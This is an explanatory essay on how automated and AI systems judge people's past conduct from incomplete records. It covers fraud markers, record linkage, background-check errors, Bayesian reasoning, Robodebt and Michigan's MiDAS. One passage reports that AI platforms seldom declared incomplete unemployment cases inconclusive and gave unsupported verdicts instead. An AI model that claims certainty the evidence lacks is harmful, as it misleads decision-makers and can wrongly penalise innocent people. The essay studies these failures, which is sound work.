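# How AI systems should judge people's past conduct from incomplete and ambiguous records

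## What it means to judge a person from a record

Governments, employers, banks and online platforms use automated systems to decide questions about people's past conduct, such as whether someone obtained a benefit by fraud, has a criminal conviction, or broke a website's rules. The systems work from a *record*, meaning stored data about a person that a decision-maker consults, such as a benefit file, a court entry or an account's history of violations. A *trace* is an item in a record that an event left behind, such as a flight booking, a bank transfer or a deleted post. Traces are often few, sometimes belong to somebody else, and seldom show what the person was thinking. The systems may therefore penalize innocent people and miss guilty ones.

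A British banking dispute shows the difficulty. A man known as Mr M received £600 that another bank's customer had sent to pay for a car rental, and that bank reported the payment as fraud. Only £20 stayed with Mr M. In March 2024 his bank, Monzo, closed his account and put a fraud marker against his name in the database of Cifas, a fraud prevention service with nearly 800 member organisations. The same record could come from a money mule, someone who passes stolen money through their own account for a cut, or from a man helping a friend with what he believed was a genuine car rental. Monzo read Mr M's messages as proof that he knew about the fraud, while the ombudsman who settled the dispute thought they supported him. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5652095* (2025), she held that the payment alone did not show that he knew, and told Monzo to remove the marker.

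She also decided a very similar case that year. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5602962*, payments of £550, £30 and £30 had arrived in Mr T's account and moved straight on. He too said he had been doing someone a favour, in his case a roommate, and had messages to show. After an investigator sided with the bank, he admitted that he had signed up over WhatsApp to pass money on for 20% of it. His marker stayed in place. The bank entries in the two cases hardly differ, and Mr T's confession, rather than his bank statements, made his case certain.

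Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when the available record fits two or more incompatible accounts of what happened. Judgments based on such records can affect many people. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) counts more than 13,000 money-mule recordings in the first half of 2026, 57% of them against people under 30.

The task is to decide what a named person did, and in what state of mind, from data that somebody collected for another purpose. Banks, for example, keep ledgers to move money, and those ledgers don't record motive. In a 1990 passage reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, the Supreme Court of Canada described the facts about the parties to a case as who did what, where, when and how, and "with what motive and intent". Motive and intent often decide the judgment. Gilman (2026) explains in *Code and Consequences*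 that welfare fraud generally means an *intentional* misrepresentation or omission, so the same wrong figure on a form can be a fraud or a mistake.

### Judging the past and predicting the future

Judging what someone did differs from predicting what they will do. When a lender asks whether a borrower will default, nobody knows yet, not even the borrower. Whether someone did something in the past is already settled, even if the decision-maker doesn't know the answer. Asking the person may remove some of that uncertainty, because they may know what happened and be able to prove it.

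A man known as Mr B had that kind of proof, which nobody can use to rebut a forecast. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5778011* concerns two fraud reports about payments into his account. He said the payments were friends repaying cash loans, and he had kept messages exchanged with one of the payers. Monese, the account provider, argued that he had fabricated the messages. The ombudsman disagreed, thought the fraud reports might well be malicious, and ordered the marker's removal.

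People can't always prove what they know, however, especially about their own state of mind. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5890520* concerns a teenager who let a stranger use his account, supposedly to trade cryptocurrency. He told the bank the truth but gave the ombudsman service a different story, and he seems to have been hiding the truth from his mother. The ombudsman wrote that neither her service nor the bank could know definitively whether he had seen the potential for fraud. She ordered the removal of the fraud marker against him because the database's rules require more than suspicion. Such a rule settles ambiguous cases in the person's favour, so some real money mules keep a clean record.

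It is debatable how much the distinction between judging past conduct and predicting future conduct matters morally. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, compare a system that sends police patrols wherever historical data predict crime with one that searches camera footage after someone reports a crime. On one view they consider, the camera search is better because it tracks the truth. If there had been no crime, it would have detected nothing, but the forecast would have been the same. They find a blanket preference for the camera search too crude, since it is reasonable to post officers at a busy station because of a forecast. That seems right about patrols, but it is still a good test of any trace to ask what the evidence would have looked like had the person been innocent. If a friend had duped Mr M, the £600 would still have arrived, so its arrival is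 excellent evidence of a payment but very little evidence of what he knew.

In practice, predicting future conduct and judging past conduct get confused in both directions. *Is your model predicting the past? (2022)* separates forward prediction, which relies on the effects of what an individual does, from backward prediction, which reproduces existing patterns. A model that a lender buys to forecast defaults may be doing a good deal of backward prediction. Eubanks (2022), in *The Shakedown State*, describes the opposite confusion. Proponents promote fraud-detection tools as a way to "predict and prevent" improper payments, and agencies then use them on old claims to "predict" what has already happened.

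According to *The 2022-23 Budget* from California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's employment department hired a contractor in December 2020 to review nearly 10 million pandemic unemployment claims and give them "fraud scores". Based on the scores, the department stopped payment on 1.1 million claims without warning the claimants, who then had to verify their identity or permanently lose their accounts. At least 600,000 of those claims proved legitimate. Such a score reflects how closely a claim's features resemble those of fraudulent claims. A close resemblance can be a good reason to investigate a claim, but the department acted as if someone had already investigated.

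When the department estimated fraud in its regular state programme, it also counted claims as fraudulent if the worker had not confirmed their identity on request. The Legislative Analyst's Office pointed out that many of these people had already run out of benefits and had little reason to log in, and that others may have given up after failing to get their documents through. The department estimated $1.3 billion in fraud, while an estimate the Office drew from a state task force's findings was $100 million.

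Regulators have tried to separate guesses from findings. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* to label an AI system's outputs about people as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts". The EU's AI Act goes further for criminal offences by banning predictions of a person's offending based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's *Recital 42*, an explanatory clause of the Act, supports the ban with the principle that people should always be judged on their "actual behaviour". The ban is narrow and does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

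### Where these judgments happen, and what makes them

Most of the judgments at issue arise in three settings. One is fraud detection in benefits and finance, which includes the cases of Mr M and the California claimants. Both false accusations and real fraud are well documented there. Gilman, a severe critic of these systems, cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion from American unemployment insurance during the pandemic, and she attributes today's benefits fraud largely to organised criminal syndicates.

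The second setting is background screening, in which an employer or landlord consults court and police records about an applicant. A court may have settled long ago what the applicant did, but the records can also contain arrests and allegations that nobody ever proved. Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, describe how such records continue to affect jobs and housing after a sentence ends, and how AI uses past acts to predict whether someone is dangerous or trustworthy. They give the example of going from "This person said X in 2008" to "this person believes X today", an inference that can be wrong even when the record is accurate.

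The third setting is the account history on an online platform, which includes posts, complaints from other users and strikes. The platform has to decide whether the user broke a rule, and often whether this violation, on top of earlier ones, warrants closing the account. *How do we ensure the accuracy of personal information in our profiling tools?* repeats the ICO's advice about guesses and also warns that the behaviour a tool tries to classify may be subjective.

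The oldest approach is rule-based data matching, in which a program compares two sets of records, say a payroll and a list of benefit claimants, and reports the inconsistencies. Under the Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice*, which covers a large British matching exercise, nobody may assume that a match is due to fraud, error or anything else until a person has investigated. Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked that restraint. As Eubanks recounts, it divided a year's earnings by 26 and treated any gap between that fortnightly average and the person's own reports as an overpayment. People with uneven wages could show a gap without owing anything.

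Statistical scoring replaces the fixed rule with a model that learns from past cases which features tend to go with fraud. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses one on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department says the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that people always make the final decision. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, its correct flags lead to about 2,300 rejections a year, under 0.2% of all applications.

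The newest systems are language models that read a file and write a verdict. In 2026 Nevada prepared to use a Google tool for unemployment appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes the procedure: the tool reviews the evidence from a hearing, checks the law and drafts a ruling, in about five minutes, and a human referee must sign it off. In tests on old appeals it sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, faults that the agency's director says are fixed. The contract requires that state workers find nine rulings in ten correct. (That measures agreement with the reviewers, who can be wrong about what happened too.)

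### Counting the errors

All these systems can produce a *flag*, which marks a person as a suspected wrongdoer before anyone has established what happened. A *sanction* is any step that harms the person's interests, such as stopping a payment, refusing them a job, closing their account, or reporting them to the police. In a hypothetical example, a system examines 1,000 people, 20 of whom did what it is checking for.

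| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Did not do it | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, the share of the population that did it, is 2%. The 49 innocent people who were flagged are *false positives*, a term that also covers anyone sanctioned for something they did not do. The 4 people who did it but were not flagged are *false negatives*.

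Two rates describe the 49, and people often confuse them. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent people whom the system flags: 49 out of 980, or 5%. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged people who are innocent: 49 out of 65, or about 75%. An innocent person who wants to know their chance of being flagged needs the first rate, while an official reviewing a flagged file needs the second. The second also depends on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 people were guilty and the system flagged the same shares of guilty and innocent people as before, it would flag 160 guilty people and 40 innocent ones, and the false discovery rate would drop to 20%. Overall accuracy is no help here, because the system in the table classifies 94.7% of people correctly, while one that never flagged anybody would classify 98% correctly.

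Most published figures are false discovery rates, the share of accused people who are innocent, even when they are called something else. California's was at least 55%. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports two-thirds for a British housing benefit system, and Gilman quotes a court that called 93% of Michigan's automated fraud findings "false-positives", though this too is a false discovery rate. California's data also allow a rough floor for the share of innocent people who are accused. The state stopped 600,000 legitimate claims out of at most some 10 million, or roughly 6%, so even a rate that sounds tolerable can affect many people. People don't necessarily do better than automated systems. When the department's own staff picked out claims for closer review, they found one fraud for every 500 claims they flagged.

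Most systems first compute each person's probability of wrongdoing, then flag anyone above a *threshold*, the probability that must be exceeded before a given step is taken. A lower threshold would catch some of the 4 but also flag some of the 931, so the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The probabilities also need *calibration*, which means they should match outcomes, so that about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% prove true. Calibrated scores for the 65 flagged people in the table would average about 25%, and few officials would mistake that for a finding of guilt.

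Good calibration is still not enough. A system that gave all 1,000 people a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated but would identify nobody. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) distinguish calibration, which concerns how sure a system should be of its answer on the information given, from the prior question of whether there is enough information to answer at all. They gave four leading AI platforms unemployment cases, some with a legally necessary fact left out. The right response to those incomplete cases was to call the matter inconclusive, which the platforms did only 15% of the time on average. Refusing to give a verdict because the record does not support one is called *abstention*. It is one part of *epistemic humility*, which means claiming no more certainty than the evidence supports and saying what is missing.

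### From record to appeal

A judgment passes through several stages, and a mistake at an early stage carries into the later ones. A person or program has to match the record to the right individual, then infer an act from the traces and an intention from the act, sometimes using statistics about people who are only similar. The organisation sets a threshold and flags anyone who exceeds it. Staff may or may not check the flag before a sanction follows. If the account already has findings against it, the new one is added to them and can push the total over a limit. Finally, the person can respond, if the system allows it. *Contestability* is the practical ability to challenge a judgment with evidence and have it reversed if it is wrong. Mr M had it, but he complained only in January 2025, after trouble with his main bank account. By the time the ombudsman ruled that summer, the marker had been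 against his name for more than a year.

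## Matching records to the right person

The fraud marker against Mr M was tied to his own bank account. Many records are harder to match to one person, because courts, insurers and benefit offices use different ID numbers and their records often share only names, birth dates and addresses. *Record linkage* means deciding whether two records concern the same person. A wrong link can attribute a stranger's convictions to an applicant, while a missed link can hide convictions the applicant does have.

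A name alone is a poor basis for deciding whether a record belongs to a particular person. *We are not alone! (at least, most of us)* (2017) estimates that the large majority of people in countries such as France and the United States share both their first and last names with at least one other person.

### How record linkage works

*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) traces the most widely used method to 1969, when the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised earlier work by Newcombe and colleagues. A program takes a pair of records, say a job application and a court entry, and compares fields such as forename, surname, birth date and city. For each field it needs two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to the same person. The second, *u*, is the chance that it agrees if they belong to different people.

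Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, describes *m* as a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. Here *m* is how often a detail agrees when two records belong to the same person, and *u* is how often it agrees when they belong to different people. Birth dates might agree in only 98% of true matches because of typing errors, so *m* is 0.98. Among people whose ages span about 30 years, two strangers share a birth date roughly once in 10,000 pairs, so *u* is 0.0001. Agreement on birth date therefore multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*, or 9,800. Agreement on sex only doubles the odds, since two strangers are the same sex about half the time.

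A disagreement multiplies the odds by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which for these birth dates is about 0.02. Programs usually take logarithms to base 2, as Resnick (2017) sets out, so that they can add *match weights* instead of multiplying ratios:

*W* = log₂(prior odds) + the sum of log₂(*m*/*u*) over fields that agree + the sum of log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)) over fields that disagree

The prior odds are the odds of a match before anyone compares the fields. A total weight *W* corresponds to a match probability of 2^*W*/(1 + 2^*W*), so a weight of 0 means 50% and a weight of 7 means about 99%.

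Splink's example starts from a prior weight of −6.67, or about 1 chance in 100. The forename adds 4.74, the surname 6.49 and the email address 8.00, while the birth date and the city subtract 1.97 and 1.12. The total is 9.48, which makes a match about 99.9% likely even though two of the five fields count against it. That probability may be right for two files that cover many of the same people. If the program had searched a population of 300 million with no other reason to suspect a match, the prior weight would be about −28, and the same comparison would give a probability of about 0.02%.

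The program then applies two cutoffs. It links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and leaves the pairs in between for a person to examine, a step called clerical review. As *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains, Fellegi and Sunter proved that their rule sends the fewest pairs to review for given rates of wrong links and missed links. An organisation that skips the review has to link or reject the doubtful pairs without examining them, and so accepts more of at least one kind of error.

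Adding up the weights also assumes that agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely, whether the records belong to the same person or to different people. Relatives break this assumption because they often share both a surname and an address. *Nationwide accused of wrongly linking driver to his father's claims* (Romero, 2026) describes a proposed class action in which a driver alleges that Nationwide, a large American insurer, gave the data company LexisNexis the wrong claims history for him, and that three disputes failed to fix it.

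The share of records that a company links shows little about whether the links are correct. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (2026) examines commercial files that tie American voters to mobile advertising identifiers, the codes advertisers use to recognise a phone or tablet. Across five states, the vendor had attached 7.68 million identifiers to 2.29 million voters, and 24% of the identifiers were attached to voter records that had at least ten identifiers each. Some of those links may be correct, since people replace devices, but others may lead to a relative who shares the tablet. Anyone who used such a file to decide who wrote a post could easily accuse the wrong member of a household.

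### What each extra detail adds

Suppose 30,000 people in a country of 300 million, or 1 in 10,000, have the same full name. If their birth dates are spread evenly over about 20,000 days, or 55 years, each of them shares a birth date with about 1.5 of the others on average.

An employer now finds a court record with an applicant's name and birth date. If the record was equally likely to concern anyone with that name, the chance that it is the applicant's is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. The match weights give the same answer, since −28.2 for the prior, 13.3 for the name and 14.3 for the birth date add up to −0.6, which is slightly worse than even odds. The table adds a middle initial or middle name and, for simplicity, ignores typing errors.

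| What agrees | Other people expected to fit | Chance that the record is the applicant's |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 30,000 | 0.003% |
| Name and birth date | 1.5 | 40% |
| Name, birth date and a middle initial that 1 in 10 people share | 0.15 | 87% |
| Name, birth date and a middle name that 1 in 100 people share | 0.015 | 98.5% |

If the court record has no middle name, the chance that it belongs to the applicant stays at 40%. An address is harder to use, because people move. Suppose the applicant lives in a city with a thousandth of the population, and 60% of true matches have the same city in both records. If the cities agree, the chance rises from 40% to more than 99%. If they differ, it falls only to about 21%, so a different city is weak evidence that the record belongs to somebody else.

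### Name-only matching and the terrorist list

From 2002, the credit reporting agency TransUnion sold businesses an extra check that compared their customers' names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom it is generally illegal to do business. The check used only first and last names, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The salesman refused because Ramirez's name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife had to buy the car in her own name.

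The credit report itself contained enough information to clear him. It listed his birth year as 1976 and his middle initial as L, and it printed the details of the two men he supposedly matched, Sergio Humberto, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto, born in the 1960s. These facts come from the appeals court's opinion, which TransUnion (2020) reprinted in an appendix to its Supreme Court petition. On the figures used earlier, a conflicting birth date cuts the odds of a match to about a fiftieth. TransUnion already used such details for other records, requiring at least one identifier besides the name before it added a tax lien or bankruptcy to anyone's report.

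An earlier customer, Sandra Cortez, had won a case over the same product. TransUnion responded by changing "match" to "potential match" in its alerts and by requiring exact agreement on first and last names. The second change cut what the court called the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. Even so, TransUnion could not show that any of its alerts was correct, so the false discovery rate, the share of alerts that were wrong, may have been 100%. The base rate was tiny because very few people on the list could have been applying for American car loans.

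The word "potential" did little to protect the people it described. According to the National Law Review, the court in the Cortez case had held that accuracy "requires more than merely allowing for the possibility of accuracy". The Supreme Court later accepted that calling someone a potential terrorist harms them in much the same way as calling them a terrorist. A caveat is useful if the reader then checks, but the salesman who turned Ramirez away had refused to check.

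Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, which the appeals court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. It held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could claim damages for the false alerts. It compared the other files to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. A person may therefore be unable to claim damages for a false match until someone passes it on, and by then they may already have been refused a loan or a job.

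### Background checks against official records

For *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024), Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart measured how often criminal background checks go wrong. They interviewed 101 people in New Jersey and compared three reports on each: the official state record, a private check of the kind that federal law regulates, and a report from an unregulated data provider. In Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out*, Stewart explains that the state record is linked to a person's fingerprints, while private companies link records by names, aliases and birth dates. The charge counts in the table come from Accurso's *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives*, except for the 42%, which is derived from his other figures.

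| | Regulated check | Unregulated check |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one false positive | 60% | 50% |
| People with at least one false negative | 90% | 92% |
| Official charges missed, out of 1,323 | 672 (50.8%) | 1,065 (80.5%) |
| Reported charges that the state record lacked | 472 | 715 |
| The same, as a share of all charges reported | 42% | 73.5% |

Lageson and Stewart distinguish three kinds of error. Mismatched data omit charges that a person faced. Missing case outcomes leave a record incomplete and misleading. Incorrect data add charges that the official record doesn't contain. The same person could be affected by all three. Of the 101 people studied, 24 appeared to have no record in the private sources.

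One participant's state record listed two drug convictions, from 1986 and 1991. His regulated check added 78 charges, with convictions for armed robbery, burglary and arson. Stewart describes what seems to be the same man and says that he had once used an alias similar to one used by another man with a long record, and that the companies had merged the two men's records.

Another participant lost a job because of a conviction for assaulting a police officer that belonged to a stranger with the same name, the same birthday and three of the same last four social security digits. The three matching digits are weaker evidence than they seem, because true matches nearly always agree on all four. If clerks get exactly one of the four wrong in 2% of true matches, and strangers agree on exactly three by chance in 0.36% of cases, the near-agreement multiplies the odds of a true match by less than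 six. Combined with the name and birth date in the earlier example, it would give a probability of about 79% that the record belongs to the right person.

The study shows that serious errors are common among people like its participants, but its percentages don't apply to everyone who undergoes a check. With a sample of 101, a figure of 60% would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way even if the sample were random, which it wasn't. Legal aid organisations referred the participants, all of whom had faced at least one charge, so the study can't show how often checks wrongly report a record for people who have none. The study also counts any charge missing from the New Jersey record as a false positive. This is broader than "something they did not do", because the state could have failed to enter a genuine charge or have since erased it.

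*After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) reports that 22% of the people whom a federal computer check flagged as possible noncitizen voters were citizens. State officials had complained of faulty data from the system that summer, according to *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (ABC News, 2026). The 22% is a false discovery rate for people, so it isn't comparable with the New Jersey shares, but it confirms that official systems also make these mistakes.

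### Missing outcomes and stale copies

A record can belong to the right person and still mislead. An arrest with no recorded outcome suggests that the case is still open, just as British officials once took a travel record with no return trip as a sign that a parent had emigrated. In the New Jersey study, prosecutors had charged one woman with attempted murder after a minor collision with a police officer's car. A judge dismissed that charge and replaced it with resisting arrest, but her regulated background check still showed two counts of attempted murder. She told the researchers that landlords and employers routinely turned her down.

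These gaps are partly due to cost. Many states restrict access to their official criminal histories, so companies collect whatever records are cheap and public. Lageson describes these records as "all pre-conviction" in The Appeal's *Background Check Industry Profits Off ‘Digital Punishment,’ Despite Flawed Data*. A company that buys arrest data does not automatically learn if prosecutors later drop the case.

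Copies also go out of date. In *Big Data*, Cromartie describes a woman in Colorado who sought a protection order against her former partner. Her lawyers found a record of an earlier criminal matter involving him in a private online database. A court had expunged the record, so the law no longer allowed it to count against him, but the database's operator had never removed its copy. The man had not known that the copy existed. The judge admitted it as evidence, and the man lost. The old record may have been true, since expungement doesn't establish that nothing happened, but using it defeated a legal decision about how long it should count.

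Some states require companies to refresh their data for this reason. According to the National Consumer Law Center, some companies have ignored those requirements and reported expunged records anyway. The center adds that a report may list the same arrest several times, and that the company's algorithm may then recommend refusing the applicant because of the repetition. Two entries copied from one arrest are no better evidence than one, but a program that counts entries can't distinguish them from two separate arrests unless it has data on where each entry came from.

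Errors in records spread more easily than corrections do. A court may send its data to a state agency, which passes it to a screening company, which sells it to an employer, and each keeps its own copy. Lageson says that a person with a faulty record has to pay the court for a paper copy of the outcome, then take it to the employer and to every other company that might report the error. A system that kept the source and date of each entry could at least check the original before anyone relied on a copy.

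### The case for broad matching

Companies have reasons to report doubtful matches. A missed conviction can be disastrous. Accurso describes a Boston home-care company that hired a man with six felonies, one for abusing an elderly client, without checking his background. He murdered a disabled man and the man's grandmother, and their estate won $26.5 million. Strict matching would also miss some true records, because a clerk who swaps two digits in a birth date can make a guilty person's record appear to belong to someone else.

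The companies also can't compare identifiers they don't have. Their trade association has defended access to court records, and Ellman, its senior vice president for public policy, points readers to an article arguing that California's courts must allow criminal checks to protect the public. He also lists an account of a 2020 appeals ruling that permits companies to report criminal records they have not matched to the applicant. On this view, the company reports possible matches and the employer works out which ones belong to the applicant.

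That argument is strongest when no better identifier is available, and it doesn't excuse TransUnion, which had the birth dates. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, took the position in 2021 that matching on names alone falls short of the law's accuracy standard. It has also warned, as Accurso notes, that such matching is especially error-prone for Hispanic, Black and Asian people, because those groups have fewer distinct surnames. Loose matching doesn't reliably catch the guilty either. The regulated checks in New Jersey missed half of the official charges and added 472 that the state had no record of.

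Stewart suggests that states or the FBI could run the checks instead, using fingerprints. This would mostly settle whose record it is, but not how each case ended. The Appeal cites two reports that found between 50% and 80% of FBI records at least partly inaccurate or incomplete. An easier improvement is to ask the applicant for more details when a match falls in the doubtful middle band. Applicants can usually supply a middle name or an old address, which in the worked example is enough to turn a 40% match into a near-certainty or rule it out. It makes sense to ask before the report goes out because, although American law lets people dispute an error afterwards, the employer may have hired someone else by then.

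## Inferring what happened and what was intended

Even when a record belongs to the right person, it may not show what they did. Suppose an employer told the tax office that it paid a woman $3,000 one spring, and her unemployment benefit file for the same weeks shows no earnings. She may have hidden the wages, but she may also have misread the form, the agency may have lost her declaration, or somebody else may have worked under her social security number. Only in the first case did she commit fraud, but the records would show the same discrepancy in all four.

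### Comparing rival accounts

Bayes' rule shows how far a trace should change a decision-maker's mind. In its odds form, it is:

odds of guilt after the trace = odds of guilt before the trace × (probability of the trace if guilty ÷ probability of the trace if innocent)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, and the *m*/*u* of record linkage is one example. With a ratio of 10, odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. If the trace is equally likely under guilt and innocence, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however suspicious the trace looks. The £600 arriving in Mr M's account was a trace of this kind.

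There are usually several innocent accounts of a trace, and some predict it better than others. The table applies the rule to the woman's discrepancy, using invented figures for 10,000 claimants and assuming that only one account can be true of each person.

| Account | Claimants it is true of | Chance that it produces the discrepancy | Claimants with the discrepancy | Probability once the discrepancy appears |
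|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate fraud | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20% |
| Honest mistake | 500 | 40% | 200 | 50% |
| Agency error | 400 | 25% | 100 | 25% |
| Another person's act | 50 | 40% | 20 | 5% |
| None of these | 8,950 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The discrepancy is more likely under fraud than under any other explanation, but honest mistakes are five times as common as fraud, so only 80 of the 400 people with the discrepancy are fraudsters. The discrepancy raises the probability of fraud from 1% to 20%, which may be enough to justify an investigation but is hardly enough to justify an accusation.

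Leaving out an account makes all the others look more likely. If the agency never considers that it could be at fault, the 100 people in that row drop out of the total, and the probability of fraud rises to 80 out of 300, or 27%. If it leaves out honest mistakes instead, the probability of fraud rises to 40%. If it considers only fraud, the probability is always 100%. In general, omitting an account with probability *p* multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1/(1 − *p*).

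The starting figures matter just as much. Gilman describes a Dutch parliamentary inquiry into false fraud accusations against parents on childcare benefits. The inquiry criticised an attitude of mistrust based on an assumption that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. If the example started from 80% instead of 1%, and the other explanations kept their relative shares, the same discrepancy would make fraud about 99% likely, with nearly all of that certainty coming from the assumption.

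Better evidence of the act raises the probability of fraud only until it has ruled out the explanations in which the woman didn't do it. Suppose payslips prove that she earned the $3,000 in those weeks, and the agency's logs show that she never declared it. That rules out agency error and another person's act, which leaves 80 fraudsters and 200 people who made a mistake. The probability of fraud is now 29%, and further proof of the wages won't raise it. To raise it, the agency needs evidence that is more likely if she committed fraud than if she made a mistake, such as a forged payslip.

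### Robodebt and uncertainty about the act

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared benefit claims with tax records and used the discrepancies to choose files for review. The Robodebt Royal Commission describes how Robodebt changed this process in an overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the claimant and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay data. Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, the department used a program to prompt claimants to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the program spread the total pay reported by the employer evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. The department planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from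 three financial years.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, or A$26,000 in all, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. They truthfully reported no earnings in each of those 13 fortnights. Averaging the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have concealed A$13,000. If, to simplify the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the supposed overpayment is A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, although the person owes nothing.

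The tax office would hold the same annual total whether the person earned A$2,000 in 13 fortnights or A$1,000 in all 26, so the likelihood ratio between those accounts is 1. If the employer's figure was right, and the person claimed benefits all year but declared less than A$26,000 altogether, the total would prove that they left out some earnings. It wouldn't show which fortnights were wrong, though, and Australian law based the benefit on actual income in each fortnight.

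Averaging can also clear people who under-declared their income. Someone who claimed benefits during the half of the year they worked, and declared only A$1,000 of every A$2,000 they earned, would match the average exactly. The method works only for people with steady earnings. Many people on benefits don't have them, as social security researcher Peter Whiteford points out in ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

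The department gave people a chance to correct the figures, but it had good reason to expect that most wouldn't. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and the department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some people logged on and confirmed the correct annual total without knowing that the program would then average it. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

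It also added a 10% penalty to debts. A penalty required a finding that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income, according to the overview in the Tasmanian Times. The department's later legal advice seems to have rested on that being true wherever averaging produced a debt, which the Commission called "an extraordinary assumption". An annual income total that could not establish the debt was therefore also being used as evidence of an offence.

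In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. The Federal Court soon declared the same. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, estimates that the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

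The Royal Commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It did not find that everyone had reported their income correctly, and it accepted that irregular earnings made errors hard to avoid. Some people owed money, but the department couldn't tell them clearly how much or why.

### Grades of intent

Even when it is clear what someone did, their state of mind may be uncertain. Criminal law often grades states of mind. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template for state legislation, uses four grades: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A person may also have no fault. The table applies these grades to a woman who earned wages while on benefits and entered zero on the form.

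| Grade | State of mind | Why she entered zero |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wanted the result | To keep her full benefit |
| Knowledge | She knew the result would follow, whether or not she wanted it | To hide the job from her husband, though she knew it would mean an overpayment |
| Recklessness | She was aware of a serious risk and took it | She suspected that the wages counted but didn't check |
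| Negligence | She missed a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | She didn't read the instructions |
| None | She took reasonable care | An official had wrongly told her that the wages didn't count |

The form is identical in every row, so a program that reads only the form can't tell which row is true. It often doesn't need to, because an agency can usually reclaim an overpayment whatever the claimant was thinking, but a finding of fraud depends on which row is true.

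Some records contain evidence of intent. Suppose careless people forget to declare their wages in 10% of fortnights, and fraudsters leave them out in 90%. A single omission multiplies the odds of fraud against carelessness by 9, and three in a row multiply them by 729 if the omissions are independent. But somebody who believes that casual wages don't count will leave them out every time. Repeated omissions are therefore good evidence against carelessness but very poor evidence against a misunderstanding. The person's behavior after a clear warning is more useful, since a warning should correct a misunderstanding but may not stop a fraudster.

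### How Michigan turned discrepancies into fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began to use MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that searched for discrepancies in claims going back six years. The agency had also laid off nearly its entire fraud investigation unit. Gilman reports that when the system found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. The agency did not email, write or phone to tell claimants about the questionnaire, and people who had stopped claiming had no reason to check their accounts. If the person failed to reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, the system recorded a finding of fraud. Nobody considered whether the person had acted deliberately, negligently or by accident.

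A missing reply is weak evidence of anything. Suppose 70% of fraudsters and 60% of innocent people fail to answer such a questionnaire, the innocent mostly because they never see it. The likelihood ratio is 70/60, or about 1.17. In the earlier table, a missing reply would raise the probability of fraud from 20% to 23%, but MiDAS treated it as conclusive.

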